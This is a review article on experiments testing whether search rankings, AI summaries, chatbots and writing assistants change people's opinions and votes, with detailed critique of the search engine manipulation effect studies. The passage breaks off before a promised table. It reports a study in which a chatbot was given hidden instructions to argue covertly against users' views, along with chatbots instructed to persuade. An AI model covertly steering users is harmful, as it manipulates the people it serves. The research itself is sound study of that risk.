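# Do search rankings and AI answers change what people believe? The experimental evidence

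## When does an answer steer the person who asked?

People ask questions using search engines that return lists of web pages, search pages with a language model's summary at the top, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Writing assistants also suggest sentences unprompted. Each system selects what a person sees, and how it is worded, from far more material than anyone could read. Since 2015, researchers have run experiments to measure whether those choices change opinions, votes and purchases.

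An answer steers the person who asked when its selection or framing of material changes what they believe or choose, relative to a stated comparison. It can do this with false statements or with only true ones. Selection means deciding which facts, sources or arguments to include. Framing means presenting the same matter with a different emphasis, such as on its benefits or its harms.

### One question, five kinds of answer

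*Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024) gives "should zoos exist?" as an example of a debate with legitimate arguments on both sides, unlike whether the Earth is a sphere.

A conventional search engine answers with ten ranked links. Selection begins before the ranking, because the engine can list only documents in its index, and the people who write web pages do not represent the whole population. If zoos publish more than their critics do, the index will contain more pages that favour zoos. Searchers also do some of the selecting through the words they type, such as "zoo cruelty". The engine then scores the documents for relevance and puts them in order. Order matters because people look at and click the higher results much more than the lower ones, which is called position bias. Ranking bias occurs when results that favour one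 view are placed above results that favour another. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) explored why such a ranking shifts attitudes. Readers may give extra weight to whatever comes first, or they may simply read more documents from one side. Framing comes from the titles and the short excerpts under them, which are often all that searchers read before moving on without a click, as Rieger and colleagues point out.

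An answer box, or featured snippet, puts a passage from one web page above the links. One source gets the box, and the rest share whatever attention remains. A passage arguing that zoos save species from extinction also frames the debate around conservation instead of captivity. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that searchers tended to adopt both the box's stance and its reasons on questions such as school uniforms.

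An AI summary is text that a language model writes to appear alongside the search results. The model selects points from many pages, ranks them and frames them in its own words, all within a paragraph or two. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) built mock results pages on four health topics, including raw milk. Each page held twelve results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two 100-word summaries of each page's twelve results, one emphasising only the benefits and the other only the harms.

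A chatbot may give no links. Like a summary, it selects and frames information, but it does so over several turns, and the person can object, ask for the other side or drop the subject. It can also raise a subject the person didn't ask about, such as zoos when someone only wanted ideas for the weekend. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

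A writing assistant can suggest text to people who haven't asked it anything. When someone writing a post about zoos pauses, it might finish the sentence with a point about breeding programmes rather than one about cramped cages. It offers one continuation at a time instead of a ranked list. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested such an assistant with people writing about whether social media is good for society, and called its influence "latent persuasion". A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

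### Four things a study can measure

Reading one of these answers might change a person's factual beliefs, attitudes, stated intentions or actual choices. A factual belief is a view about what is true, such as whether zoos release the animals they breed. An attitude is an overall evaluation, such as whether zoos are good or bad. A stated intention is what people say they will do, such as visit a zoo or vote to close one. An actual choice is what they do, such as buy a ticket, vote, sign a petition or donate.

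Attitudes and beliefs are not always easy to separate. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes by averaging three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. Whether raw milk is harmful is close to a factual question, so part of what they call attitude may be belief.

More importantly, the four do not always change together. In the same experiment, summaries stressing benefits raised attitudes by 0.375 points compared with a page that had no summary. People's stated likelihood of acting accordingly, for example by drinking raw milk, rose by only 0.146 points, which could be due to chance. Summaries stressing harms lowered attitudes by 0.398 points and stated likelihood of acting by 0.347 points.

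The link between changing attitudes and changing actions can be weaker still. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition did not collect the most signatures. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Exploratory analyses suggest one reason is that attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures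 came mainly from people who already did.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI competed with professional canvassers for charitable donations, and its advantage in changing attitudes carried over to real donations. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because AI can beat people at both changing minds and getting them to act, even if the methods that change minds best are a poor guide to which methods get the most signatures.

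### Compared with what?

An answer has changed people's minds if they would have thought something else without it. The simplest check is to ask them what they think before and after they read it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, covers both studies that do this and studies that compare groups, and finds that researchers treat a shift of either type as strong evidence of persuasion. A before-and-after difference is weaker evidence than a difference between groups, because opinions can also change with the news or because a questionnaire made someone think. Asking people afterwards what they used to believe doesn't solve this, because when Jakesch and colleagues did so, they found that the assistant's slant had influenced even those recollections.

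Experiments randomly assign people to see different answers, so the groups are alike on average in every other respect. A control group goes through the same procedure without the feature being tested. Researchers must still choose what the control group sees instead, and the size of the result depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose researchers assign 4,000 people at random to four groups of 1,000 and then ask everyone whether zoos should exist. The numbers are invented.

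| What the group read | People who say zoos should exist |
|---|---|
| No answer | 500 (50%) |
| A balanced answer | 540 (54%) |
| An answer slanted for zoos | 600 (60%) |
| An answer slanted against zoos | 420 (42%) |

The answer slanted for zoos gained 10 percentage points compared with no answer, 6 compared with the balanced answer, and 18 compared with the answer slanted against zoos. All three figures are correct, and a headline about the same 600 people could use any of them.

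The balanced answer moved readers 4 points in favour of zoos compared with no answer, perhaps because many had never heard of breeding programmes. Comparing the pro-zoo answer with no answer therefore overstates the effect of its slant by 4 points. The same comparison understates the effect of the anti-zoo slant, because that answer lowered opinion of zoos by 8 points relative to no answer but by 12 relative to the balanced one. Comparing the two slanted answers with each other adds their effects together. This shows how far apart two people could end up after asking the same question, but it overstates the effect of either answer alone.

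Published experiments differ in what they compare a slanted answer with. Xu and colleagues compared each slanted summary with the same results page without the summary, and found a difference of about 0.4 points in either direction. The gap between the two slants was about 0.77 points. Jakesch and colleagues compared people who wrote with a slanted assistant to people who wrote without one. In a side experiment, also about social media, Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot that presented a more positive view with one that weighed pros and cons. Because the headline numbers measure different comparisons, they shouldn't be used to rank these systems by persuasive power.

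### Reading the numbers

In the invented example, support rose from 50% to 60%. That is an increase of 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 20%, because 10 is a fifth of 50. The same 10-point rise is a larger relative increase when the starting share is smaller. A rise from 5% to 15%, for example, is a relative increase of 200%. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured that view, a difference of 10 points or 29%. Vote manipulation power, the main measure in the search engine experiments, is a relative change.

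Opinion scales come in different lengths, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Jakesch and colleagues scored every sentence that people wrote on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The groups with an assistant differed from the control group by about 0.29 on average. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d was about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

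A modest d can still mean many votes. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the attitudes of people who had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income differed by 0.36 standard deviations from those of people who had chatted about autumn. When the team recast one of its questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the difference was 21 percentage points. The conversion counts anyone who moves from neutral to mildly in favour as a whole vote, so small shifts by many people near neutral can produce a large difference in votes.

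The researchers labeled the ballot calculation post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data. They preregistered the direct comparison between the open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument, which means they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. Preregistration makes it harder to try twenty analyses and publish the most flattering one.

Participants may also have answered as they thought the researchers wanted, which is called a demand effect. To reduce this risk, Jakesch and colleagues did not put their main opinion question directly after the writing task. They also asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. A large demand effect is therefore unlikely, but participants may still have wanted their survey answers to agree with what they had just written.

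### Informing and steering

Someone who learns a relevant fact may change their mind, and often should. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2017 study of online arguments, found that factual arguments, emotional arguments and professionally curated texts all changed people's positions, and affected neutral people more than entrenched ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the conversations from which people reported learning the most also changed attitudes the most, with a correlation of 0.87. Ordinary teaching would shift people's views relative to those of a group that read nothing, so such a shift alone doesn't show that an answer steered anyone.

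To separate steering from informing, an experiment has to give both groups comparable information and vary only its selection or framing. Suppose two people ask about zoos and both read true statements, one about breeding programmes and the other about cages. If they end up with different opinions because of what they read, the choice of material made the difference. The experiment by Xu and colleagues comes close to this design. Its summaries contained only information already in the twelve results, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, yet attitudes moved toward the summary's side. The summary might still have given readers facts that were new to them, since someone who skims twelve results will miss some that a summary repeats, but it would then have influenced them by selecting which facts they noticed.

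Jakesch and colleagues argue that information explains only part of the assistant's influence in their experiment too. If the assistant had persuaded people by argument, they reason, the writing should have moved toward its view sentence by sentence, but it favored that view from the first sentence. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the first sentence could already contain text the assistant supplied.

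Researchers can show that selection matters by comparing answers with opposite slants, without defining neutrality. To find out which reader ended up further from where a fair account would have left them, they also need a balanced answer, and what counts as balanced is open to dispute. Balance could mean equal space for each side, space in proportion to what people have published, or space in proportion to the evidence. Rieger and colleagues note that equal space for people who accept climate change and people who deny it can create a false image of an open debate, and that one could defend one-sided results where the science is solid. On zoos, the evidence does not settle how much space each side should get. Two teams could each write a balanced answer in good faith, compare the same slanted answer with it, and report different amounts of steering.

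## What did the search engine manipulation experiments find?

Experiments on rankings avoid part of the difficulty of writing a balanced answer, because researchers can show everyone the same web pages and change only the order. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, did this in five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Robert Epstein is a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, the Californian non-profit that funded the work. SEME is their name for the shift in opinion toward the view that a biased ranking favours. They reported that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", a claim that newspapers repeated widely. Working out what the 20% is a percentage of takes some arithmetic.

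### A mock search engine and a foreign election

Epstein and Robertson built an imitation search engine called Kadoodle and filled it with 30 real search results, with their web pages, about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They chose a foreign election so that American participants would have no settled preference. Three independent raters judged how strongly each web page favoured either candidate. Kadoodle displayed six results on each of five pages.

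Each participant saw one of three rankings, chosen at random. The pro-Gillard ranking began with the pages that favoured her most, continued through the neutral ones and ended with the pages that favoured Abbott most. The pro-Abbott ranking listed the same pages in reverse order. A control ranking favoured neither candidate. Participants in every group could open all 30 pages.

Before searching, participants read short biographies of the two candidates. They rated each one for overall impression, trust and liking on ten-point scales, and marked how likely they were to vote for either on a scale from −5 to +5. They also said which they would vote for if the election were that day. They then searched for up to 15 minutes, stopping whenever they felt they knew enough, and answered the same questions again. Neither they nor the assistants running the sessions knew the hypothesis or who was in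 which group.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, each with 102 people, 34 assigned to each ranking. The average participant was 42 years old, rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10, and searched for 10 to 11 minutes. Participants used Kadoodle much as people use a real search engine. Their clicks declined down the list of results in nearly the same pattern as in an analysis of about 300 million real clicks, with a correlation of 0.90.

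The San Diego experiments differed in how obviously the rankings favored one candidate. Experiment 1 used the biased rankings unaltered. To disguise the bias in experiment 2, Epstein and Robertson swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that one of the six results on the first page supported the other candidate. In experiment 3, they swapped the third result with the 28th instead, which put the opposing page higher.

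In experiment 1, 31 of the 68 people in the two slanted groups initially chose the candidate their ranking would favour. After the search, 46 did. The count rose from 30 to 49 in experiment 2 and from 30 to 41 in experiment 3. But the groups had only 34 people each, and in experiment 3 the final votes of the three groups did not differ significantly. The control group and the pro-Abbott group both ended with 15 votes for Gillard and 19 for Abbott.

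### What vote manipulation power measures

Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment with a number they called vote manipulation power, or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the slanted groups who chose the favoured candidate before the search, and x′ is the number who chose that candidate afterwards. The favoured candidate is Gillard for people who saw the pro-Gillard ranking and Abbott for those who saw the pro-Abbott one. For experiment 1, x is 31 and x′ is 46, so VMP is 15/31, or 48.4%.

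The gain can also be expressed in percentage points by dividing it by the number of people who saw a slanted ranking. The counts from all five experiments are enough for both calculations.

| Experiment | People who saw a slanted ranking | Chose the favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
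| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The percentage-point gain is about half the VMP in the four experiments with two candidates, and about a third of it in India, where there were three. The ratio depends on the number of candidates because VMP is the gain divided by the share of participants who already preferred the favoured candidate. If two candidates start level, that share is half, so the VMP is twice the gain.

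Epstein and Robertson correctly describe VMP in places as the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, but elsewhere they wrongly call it the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 37.1%, while the net gain was 18.6% of the voters who saw a slanted ranking. A reader who mistakes VMP for a share of voters will therefore think the effect was twice as large as it was, or three times as large in the Indian experiment.

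VMP can be useful to a campaign manager who cares about margins. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper by Epstein's group about the order of YouTube videos, notes that VMP equals the final margin between two candidates who start level. If 100 voters are evenly split, a VMP of 37% raises the favoured candidate from 50 votes to 68.5 and leaves the opponent with 31.5, a lead of 37 points. Each voter who switches to the favoured candidate adds two votes to the margin, because the opponent loses a vote and the favoured candidate gains one. VMP doesn't equal the margin when the candidates start far apart or when there are three of them.

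The computer scientist Katharina Zweig gives the most detailed critique of the measure in *Watching the watchers*, published in 2017 by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. She objects that VMP adds the effects of two opposite manipulations, although anyone rigging a real search engine would push only one candidate. The US online figures support her point. The pro-Gillard ranking gained Gillard 24.6 points and the pro-Abbott ranking gained Abbott 12.6, which add up to about 37.

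VMP can also be described as an average of the two groups' relative increases in support, weighted by how many supporters each favoured candidate began with. It comes out close to the sum of the two point gains because the starting supporters in both groups together number about as many as one whole group. Zweig constructs a three-candidate example in which VMP reaches 110%, and concludes that the measure is very hard to interpret. The figure is unremarkable as a relative increase, because each favoured candidate in her example goes from 200 votes to 420. But the example does show that VMP can't be read as a share of voters, since no ranking can sway 110% of them.

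### Uneven gains and a drifting control group

VMP also doesn't show how unevenly the two rankings worked. In experiment 1, the number choosing Gillard in the pro-Gillard group rose from 8 to 22 of 34, while the number choosing Abbott in the pro-Abbott group rose from 23 to 24. The pro-Gillard group therefore accounted for 14 of the 15 extra votes behind the 48.4% figure.

Chance is part of the explanation. Random assignment put only 8 Gillard supporters in the 34-person pro-Gillard group, leaving 26 people who could move toward her, compared with only 11 who could move toward Abbott in the pro-Abbott group. Preferences based on one short biography are also likely to be unstable, so a group that began with so few Gillard supporters would probably move closer to an even split whatever it read next.

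Support also shifted in the control groups, where the ranking favoured neither candidate. In experiment 1, the number of people in the control group who supported Gillard fell from 17 to 14. In experiment 2 it rose from 14 to 22, a change of 24 percentage points. The pro-Abbott ranking in experiment 2 also moved eight people toward Abbott. With 34 people choosing between two candidates they didn't know, large swings can happen without any bias in the ranking.

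Zweig criticises Epstein and Robertson for leaving this drift out of their main measure. The US online experiment is large enough to show how much the omission matters. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,100 people from all 50 states through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each of them a dollar. The participants saw the disguised rankings from experiment 3 and searched for about five minutes on average.

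| Ranking shown (700 people each) | Chose Gillard before | Chose Gillard after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Gillard | 45.3% | 69.9% | +24.6 |
| Control | 47.6% | 53.9% | +6.3 |
| Pro-Abbott | 45.1% | 32.6% | −12.6 |

The pro-Gillard and pro-Abbott rankings were about equally effective after adjusting for the control group, which moved 6.3 points toward Gillard. Subtracting that shift leaves the pro-Gillard ranking with an effect of 18.3 points. The pro-Abbott ranking worked against the shift, so the adjustment raises its effect from 12.6 points to 18.9. Without the adjustment, the pro-Gillard ranking looks twice as powerful as the pro-Abbott one.

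Those two adjusted effects average 18.6 points, the same as the unadjusted gain for both groups together. Drift toward Gillard raises the result in one group and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so it cancels out when the groups are the same size. Zweig is therefore right that the separate figures for each candidate are misleading without the control group, but the drift did not inflate the combined figure.

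She suggests that participants shifted toward Gillard because Gillard was objectively the better candidate. Their politics may also have played a part, since half of the sample described themselves as liberal and Gillard led the centre-left Labor Party. Either would explain why an even-handed selection of pages helped Gillard.

The most informative comparison is between the three groups after the search, because all of them could read the same 30 pages. Gillard ended with 70% support in the group whose rankings favored her, 54% in the control group and 33% in the group whose rankings favored her opponent. The two slanted groups therefore ended 37 points apart, and 16 and 21 points from the control group. The effect remained after reweighting to match the American population, with VMPs of 36.7% and 33.5% by two methods. Among people with almost no prior knowledge, the order of the search results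 had a large effect on which candidate they picked a few minutes later.

The rankings also changed participants' ratings of the candidates, lowering the disfavoured candidate's about as much as they raised the favoured one's. Compared with the control group, people who saw the pro-Abbott ranking rated their impression of Abbott 1.35 points higher on the ten-point scale and their impression of Gillard 1.25 points lower.

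The design leaves some room for a demand effect. Participants answered the same questions twice within minutes, and in between they searched a list whose top results mostly praised one candidate. The control group can't rule this out, because nothing in its list suggested which candidate to move toward.

### Real voters in India

Epstein and Robertson knew that a past election in a distant country was an easy test, so they ran their fifth experiment during India's 2014 election for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, before voting ended. They recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters who described themselves as undecided and had not yet voted. Each saw search results ranked in favour of Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group.

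| Favoured candidate | Supporters before | Supporters after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 115 of 709 (16.2%) | 144 (20.3%) | 4.1 | 25.2% |
| Kejriwal | 183 of 688 (26.6%) | 199 (28.9%) | 2.3 | 8.7% |
| Modi | 430 of 753 (57.1%) | 462 (61.4%) | 4.2 | 7.4% |

Gandhi and Modi gained almost the same share of voters. Gandhi's relative gain was more than three times Modi's only because Gandhi started with fewer supporters. The combined number of supporters rose from 728 to 805, which is a VMP of 10.6%, or 3.6 percentage points. Zweig summarizes the data most plainly, putting the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

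Nobody saw a neutral ranking, but people shown a ranking that favoured a candidate can be compared with people shown one that favoured a rival. Support for each candidate fell slightly in the second group. Relative to that group, the favourable ranking increased support by about 5 points for Gandhi, 5 for Kejriwal and 7 for Modi. The closest equivalent in the US online experiment is the gap between the two opposite rankings, which was 37 points.

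The 10.6% figure is well below the "20% or more" that Epstein and Robertson announced. Zweig traces the 20% to a second calculation on the Indian data, in which Epstein and Robertson removed the 56 participants who chose the favoured candidate before the search and abandoned that candidate afterwards. This reduced the starting count from 728 to 672, left the final count at 805, and raised VMP to 19.8%.

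They justified this by arguing that a search company would know its users well enough to avoid showing biased rankings to people who would react against them. That is a guess about what a company could do, and dropping these people is an unsound way to measure the effect. It discards only the people who count against the hypothesis, so it would produce a positive result even if rankings had no influence. Suppose 56 people had moved away from the favoured candidate and another 56 had moved toward the same candidate, for no particular reason. The true VMP would be zero, but dropping the 56 who moved away would raise it to 8.3%.

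The removed participants also show that the net gain of 77 combines 133 people who moved toward the favoured candidate and 56 who moved away. Epstein and Robertson give a 95% confidence interval for VMP (a range of values compatible with the data) of 8.3% to 12.8%. This interval matches the textbook formula for a simple percentage, which ignores that people moved in both directions. Allowing for both, the gain of 3.6 points has an interval of roughly 2.3 to 4.8. The effect in India was small, but chance does not explain it well.

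Midway through the election, Epstein and Robertson hired a consultant who knew Indian politics and adjusted the rankings on the consultant's advice. VMP was 9.5% before the change and 12.3% after it, which they took as a sign that better rankings would shift more votes. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and the participants after the change were different people, tested later in the campaign, so the change in the rankings may have made no difference.

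Epstein has also said that rankings can shift as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups. That number comes from the US online experiment, where the VMP among moderate Republicans was 80.0%. Zweig mistakenly attributes it to India. The paper's interval for this group, 62.5% to 97.5%, is consistent with the favored candidate's supporters rising from 20 people to 36. The highest figure in India, 72.7% among unemployed men from Kerala, is consistent with a rise from 11 people to 19. Zweig compares the search for such groups to throwing a fair die until an unusual run of sixes comes up. Dividing a sample by age, sex, income, religion, region and party will produce some small group with an extreme result. The lowest VMP in India was −11.8%, among conservative women.

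### Why Americans moved more than Indians

Participants in the US online experiment rated their familiarity with Gillard and Abbott at 1.9 out of 10 on average. In India, the averages were 7.9 for Gandhi, 7.7 for Kejriwal and 8.5 for Modi. The Americans had read one short biography of each Australian and got nearly everything else they knew from Kadoodle, so the top-ranked pages supplied most of their evidence. Indian voters could also draw on months of campaigning and years of news. Search time can't explain the gap in results, since the two groups searched for about as long, an average of 309 seconds in the US and 277 in India.

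The US sample offers some support for this explanation. VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among the few who knew more. However, knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The two experiments also differed in country, number of candidates and recruitment, any of which might have affected the results. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, report an experiment that helps separate these factors. In May 2016 they recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk who had not yet decided how to vote in the presidential election, and had them search for Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Familiarity with both candidates was about 8 out of 10. After one biased search, VMP was 11.5% in one set of 176 people and 14.3% in another. If about half of each set initially leaned towards the candidate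 the rankings favoured, support for that candidate rose by around 6 and 7 percentage points.

So American participants, using the same imitation search engine to choose between two candidates they already knew, gave a result close to India's. This makes familiarity a more likely explanation for India's lower result, and nationality and the three-way race less likely ones. The two tests with well-known candidates in a live election produced VMPs of 10% to 15%, compared with 37% to 63% for the Australian election. Epstein and colleagues emphasise that further biased searches increased the shift, but only the result after a single search is comparable to the 2015 experiments.

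One experiment fits the pattern less well. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the procedure in the days before the 2015 British election, mostly with Americans. Of the 1,200 people who saw no warning about bias, 800 saw a slanted ranking, and the VMP was 39.0%, or a little under 20 percentage points. That is close to the 37.1% for the Australian election. But participants rated their familiarity with the prime minister, David Cameron, at 5.2 out of 10 and with his opponent, Ed Miliband, at 2.8.

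The VMP was no lower than in the Australian case, even though participants were more familiar with the candidates. People who knew the candidates better moved less when the ranking favoured Cameron and more when it favoured Miliband. Rankings favouring Miliband were also more effective overall. Epstein and colleagues suggest that their liberal-leaning sample may have been readier to move toward him, or that the pages favouring Cameron were less persuasive. Knowing a politician can evidently make voters harder or easier to move, depending on whether the ranking agrees with what they already think. Most of these participants also could not vote in Britain and had little reason to have made up their minds.

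### Artificial intelligence, fracking and sexual orientation

Elections are a special case because people must eventually choose one side. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) applied the method to three other questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The three experiments had 1,137 participants in total. Epstein and Li screened out anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic.

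The procedure was otherwise similar to that of the earlier experiments. Participants read a paragraph of about 100 words for each side, chose a side, searched Kadoodle for up to 15 minutes and chose again. In the control group, results for and against alternated. Because nobody was voting, Epstein and Li renamed VMP "manipulation power" but kept the same formula.

On the topic of artificial intelligence, 124 of the 246 people in the slanted groups initially took the side that their ranking favoured, and 155 did afterwards. Support for the favoured side therefore rose by 12.6 percentage points, from 50.4% to 63.0%. The reported 25.0% is the gain of 31 people divided by the 124 who initially took that side.

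On fracking, the count rose from 136 to 178 of 286, an increase of 30.9%, or 14.7 percentage points. On sexual orientation, it rose from 135 to 159 of 252, an increase of 17.8%, or 9.5 percentage points. Participants' average familiarity with the arguments was 7.3 out of 10 for sexual orientation, compared with 3.1 to 4.2 for fracking and artificial intelligence. The effect was smallest on the most familiar topic, as the election results suggested it would be, but three topics are too few to establish a rule.

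On the 11-point scale, people who saw the pro-fracking ranking moved 0.70 points toward fracking, and people who saw the anti-fracking ranking moved 1.76 points against it. The control group, which read an alternating list, also moved 0.73 points against fracking. Relative to the control group, the pro-fracking ranking had a larger effect (1.43 points) than the anti-fracking ranking (1.03 points). The pages as a whole seem to have made a better case against fracking than for it, and ranking bias did not cause that part of the shift.

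Although the paper appeared in 2024, Epstein and Li collected all the data in March 2016. They argue that search engines have changed little since then and that the findings should still replicate, but they acknowledge that this needs checking with present-day participants. Their assumption may be fair for fracking, but it is much less safe for artificial intelligence, because the participants gave their opinions more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like it. People with so little experience of the subject would be harder to find today, and those with more experience might change their opinions less.

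The paper's title asks whether biased results can change opinions about anything at all, and the paper's answer is a cautious "perhaps". The experiments covered three topics, and participants had no strong views on them and gave their opinions minutes after searching. Within those limits, the effect clearly isn't confined to opinions about politicians.

### Who has repeated the experiments

The British, Trump–Clinton and 2024 experiments all come from Epstein's group and use the same imitation search engine and the same measure. They show that the group can reproduce its result with new material and new participants, but not whether something in its procedure, such as how it instructs participants or whom it excludes, contributes to the size of the effect. Epstein and colleagues say they did not preregister the methods of their 2025 paper. They also mention that one critic considers VMP a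 poor measure, but they note only that the criticism had not been peer reviewed and continue to use VMP without discussing the objection.

Epstein and Li write that SEME has been "partially or fully replicated multiple times" and cite fifteen works. Epstein is an author of eight of them. Some of the fifteen test something else, such as whether warnings make people less willing to disclose personal information. The seven by other researchers include work on vaccination, medical treatments, rating websites and the news sources that Google selects. They also include a preregistered experiment by Draws and colleagues, in which attitude change did not differ with the bias of the ranking. A citation in this list is weak evidence that anybody has reproduced the original finding.

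*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) mainly develops an automatic measure of ranking bias, but it also includes an independent test. American participants used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate their agreement with a statement, for example that anarchism is a viable alternative to the power of the state. They then saw up to ten results, in an order randomly chosen to be either as biased or as balanced as possible. Afterwards, they summarised their opinion, quoted evidence for it and rated the statement again.

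Across all participants, the researchers did not detect an effect of ranking bias, either in 200 trials with artificially generated documents (p = 0.67) or in 225 trials with real web pages (p = 0.25). The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. When the researchers examined only the 118 trials in which a participant had opened at least one result, they found that opinions moved in the direction of the bias (p = 0.03). They concluded that their measure helps to predict SEME.

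The conclusion needs some caution. The researchers focused on clicks after seeing how few people had clicked, and people who open articles may differ from those who don't. They also tested a smaller contrast than Epstein and Robertson's headline comparison, because they compared a biased order with a balanced one rather than pooling the gains from two opposite biases. A modest effect could easily go undetected in 200 trials.

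Still, differences in how often people clicked may explain much of the gap between this result and those of the Kadoodle experiments. Only about 10% of participants opened an article in the trials with artificial documents, and 44% did so in the trials with real pages. In the British experiment, Epstein and colleagues told participants to do at least some research before ending the search. In the Trump–Clinton experiment, they removed everyone who left without opening a page. Their percentages therefore describe people who read at least some of the ranked pages, and would overstate the effect on a population where many people read only the titles.

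## Is it the order of results or what people read that changes minds?

For a page to change someone's opinion, they have to open it and then be influenced by what it says. The page's rank could matter at either step. If a biased ranking mainly changes the opinions of people who open its pages, its influence probably comes from what they read.

Position bias helps determine which pages people read, but not how much each page influences them. Two other effects could shape what people believe after reading. In an exposure effect, people move toward the view expressed by most of the documents they have read. In an order effect, they tend to give a document more weight because it came first.

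If only what people read matters, someone who opens two pages in favour of zoos and two against has no reason to change their mind. If order matters too, they will lean toward whichever side came first in the results. Someone who opens three pages in favour and one against will probably come to view zoos more favourably because of what they read, even if the page against zoos was at the top of the list.

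The distinction affects what a fair ranking would look like. If people change their minds mainly because of what they read, a search engine can treat both sides fairly by getting people to open a mixture of pages. But if they change their minds mainly because of the order of results, one side will always have an advantage, because some page has to come first.

### Why the 2015 experiments cannot separate the two

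In Epstein and Robertson's biased rankings, all or nearly all of the six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. People who stayed near the top read mostly pages favouring that candidate, and those pages also came first. An exposure effect and an order effect would have shifted opinion the same way, which makes them hard to separate. Draws and colleagues point out the same problem in other early demonstrations of SEME, whose first pages also held more results for one side than for the other.

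### Ten balanced results in three orders

Draws and colleagues kept the first page of search results balanced and changed only its order. They collected real search results on five questions: whether social networking sites are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether mobile phone radiation is safe, whether bottled water should be banned, and whether obesity is a disease. For each question they drew ten results, five on each side, with equally strong views.

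They then scored every possible order of the ten results for bias and chose three. In the extreme order, all five results for one side came before the five for the other. The little-bias order mixed the two sides as evenly as possible, and the moderate order fell in between. Each order had two mirror-image versions, one favouring the supporting side and one favouring the opposing side.

The 364 participants all had mild views on the question they received. They imagined that the government wanted their informed opinion and spent at least two minutes with the results. On average they spent 3.3 minutes and opened 2.3 pages. They rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after viewing the results.

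Seventy percent of them moved by at least one point, but the amount of movement did not differ detectably between the three orders of results (F = 1.67, p = 0.19). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and chance alone tends to produce values near 1.

A high p-value can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. To distinguish these, the team also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 8.56 times as probable if order made no difference as if it did. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 90% confident that order made no difference. The Bayes factor depends on what effect sizes are assumed plausible if order does matter, and the team used their software's default settings for this.

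### The direction of change

The 8.56 is less decisive than it looks, because the main measure was the size of each person's change, regardless of direction. Suppose ten people see a page that puts the case for zoos first. If all ten move one point toward zoos, the average size of change is 1. It is also 1 if five move one point toward zoos and five move one point away, even though the ranking would have steered people only in the first case.

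The team had planned to use raw change, which keeps its sign. They switched because half the pages favoured one side and half the other, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They could have solved this by counting any move toward the favoured side as positive, and the averages they published for each version of the page allow that calculation. The last column below shows the result, which is half the difference between the two attitude changes.

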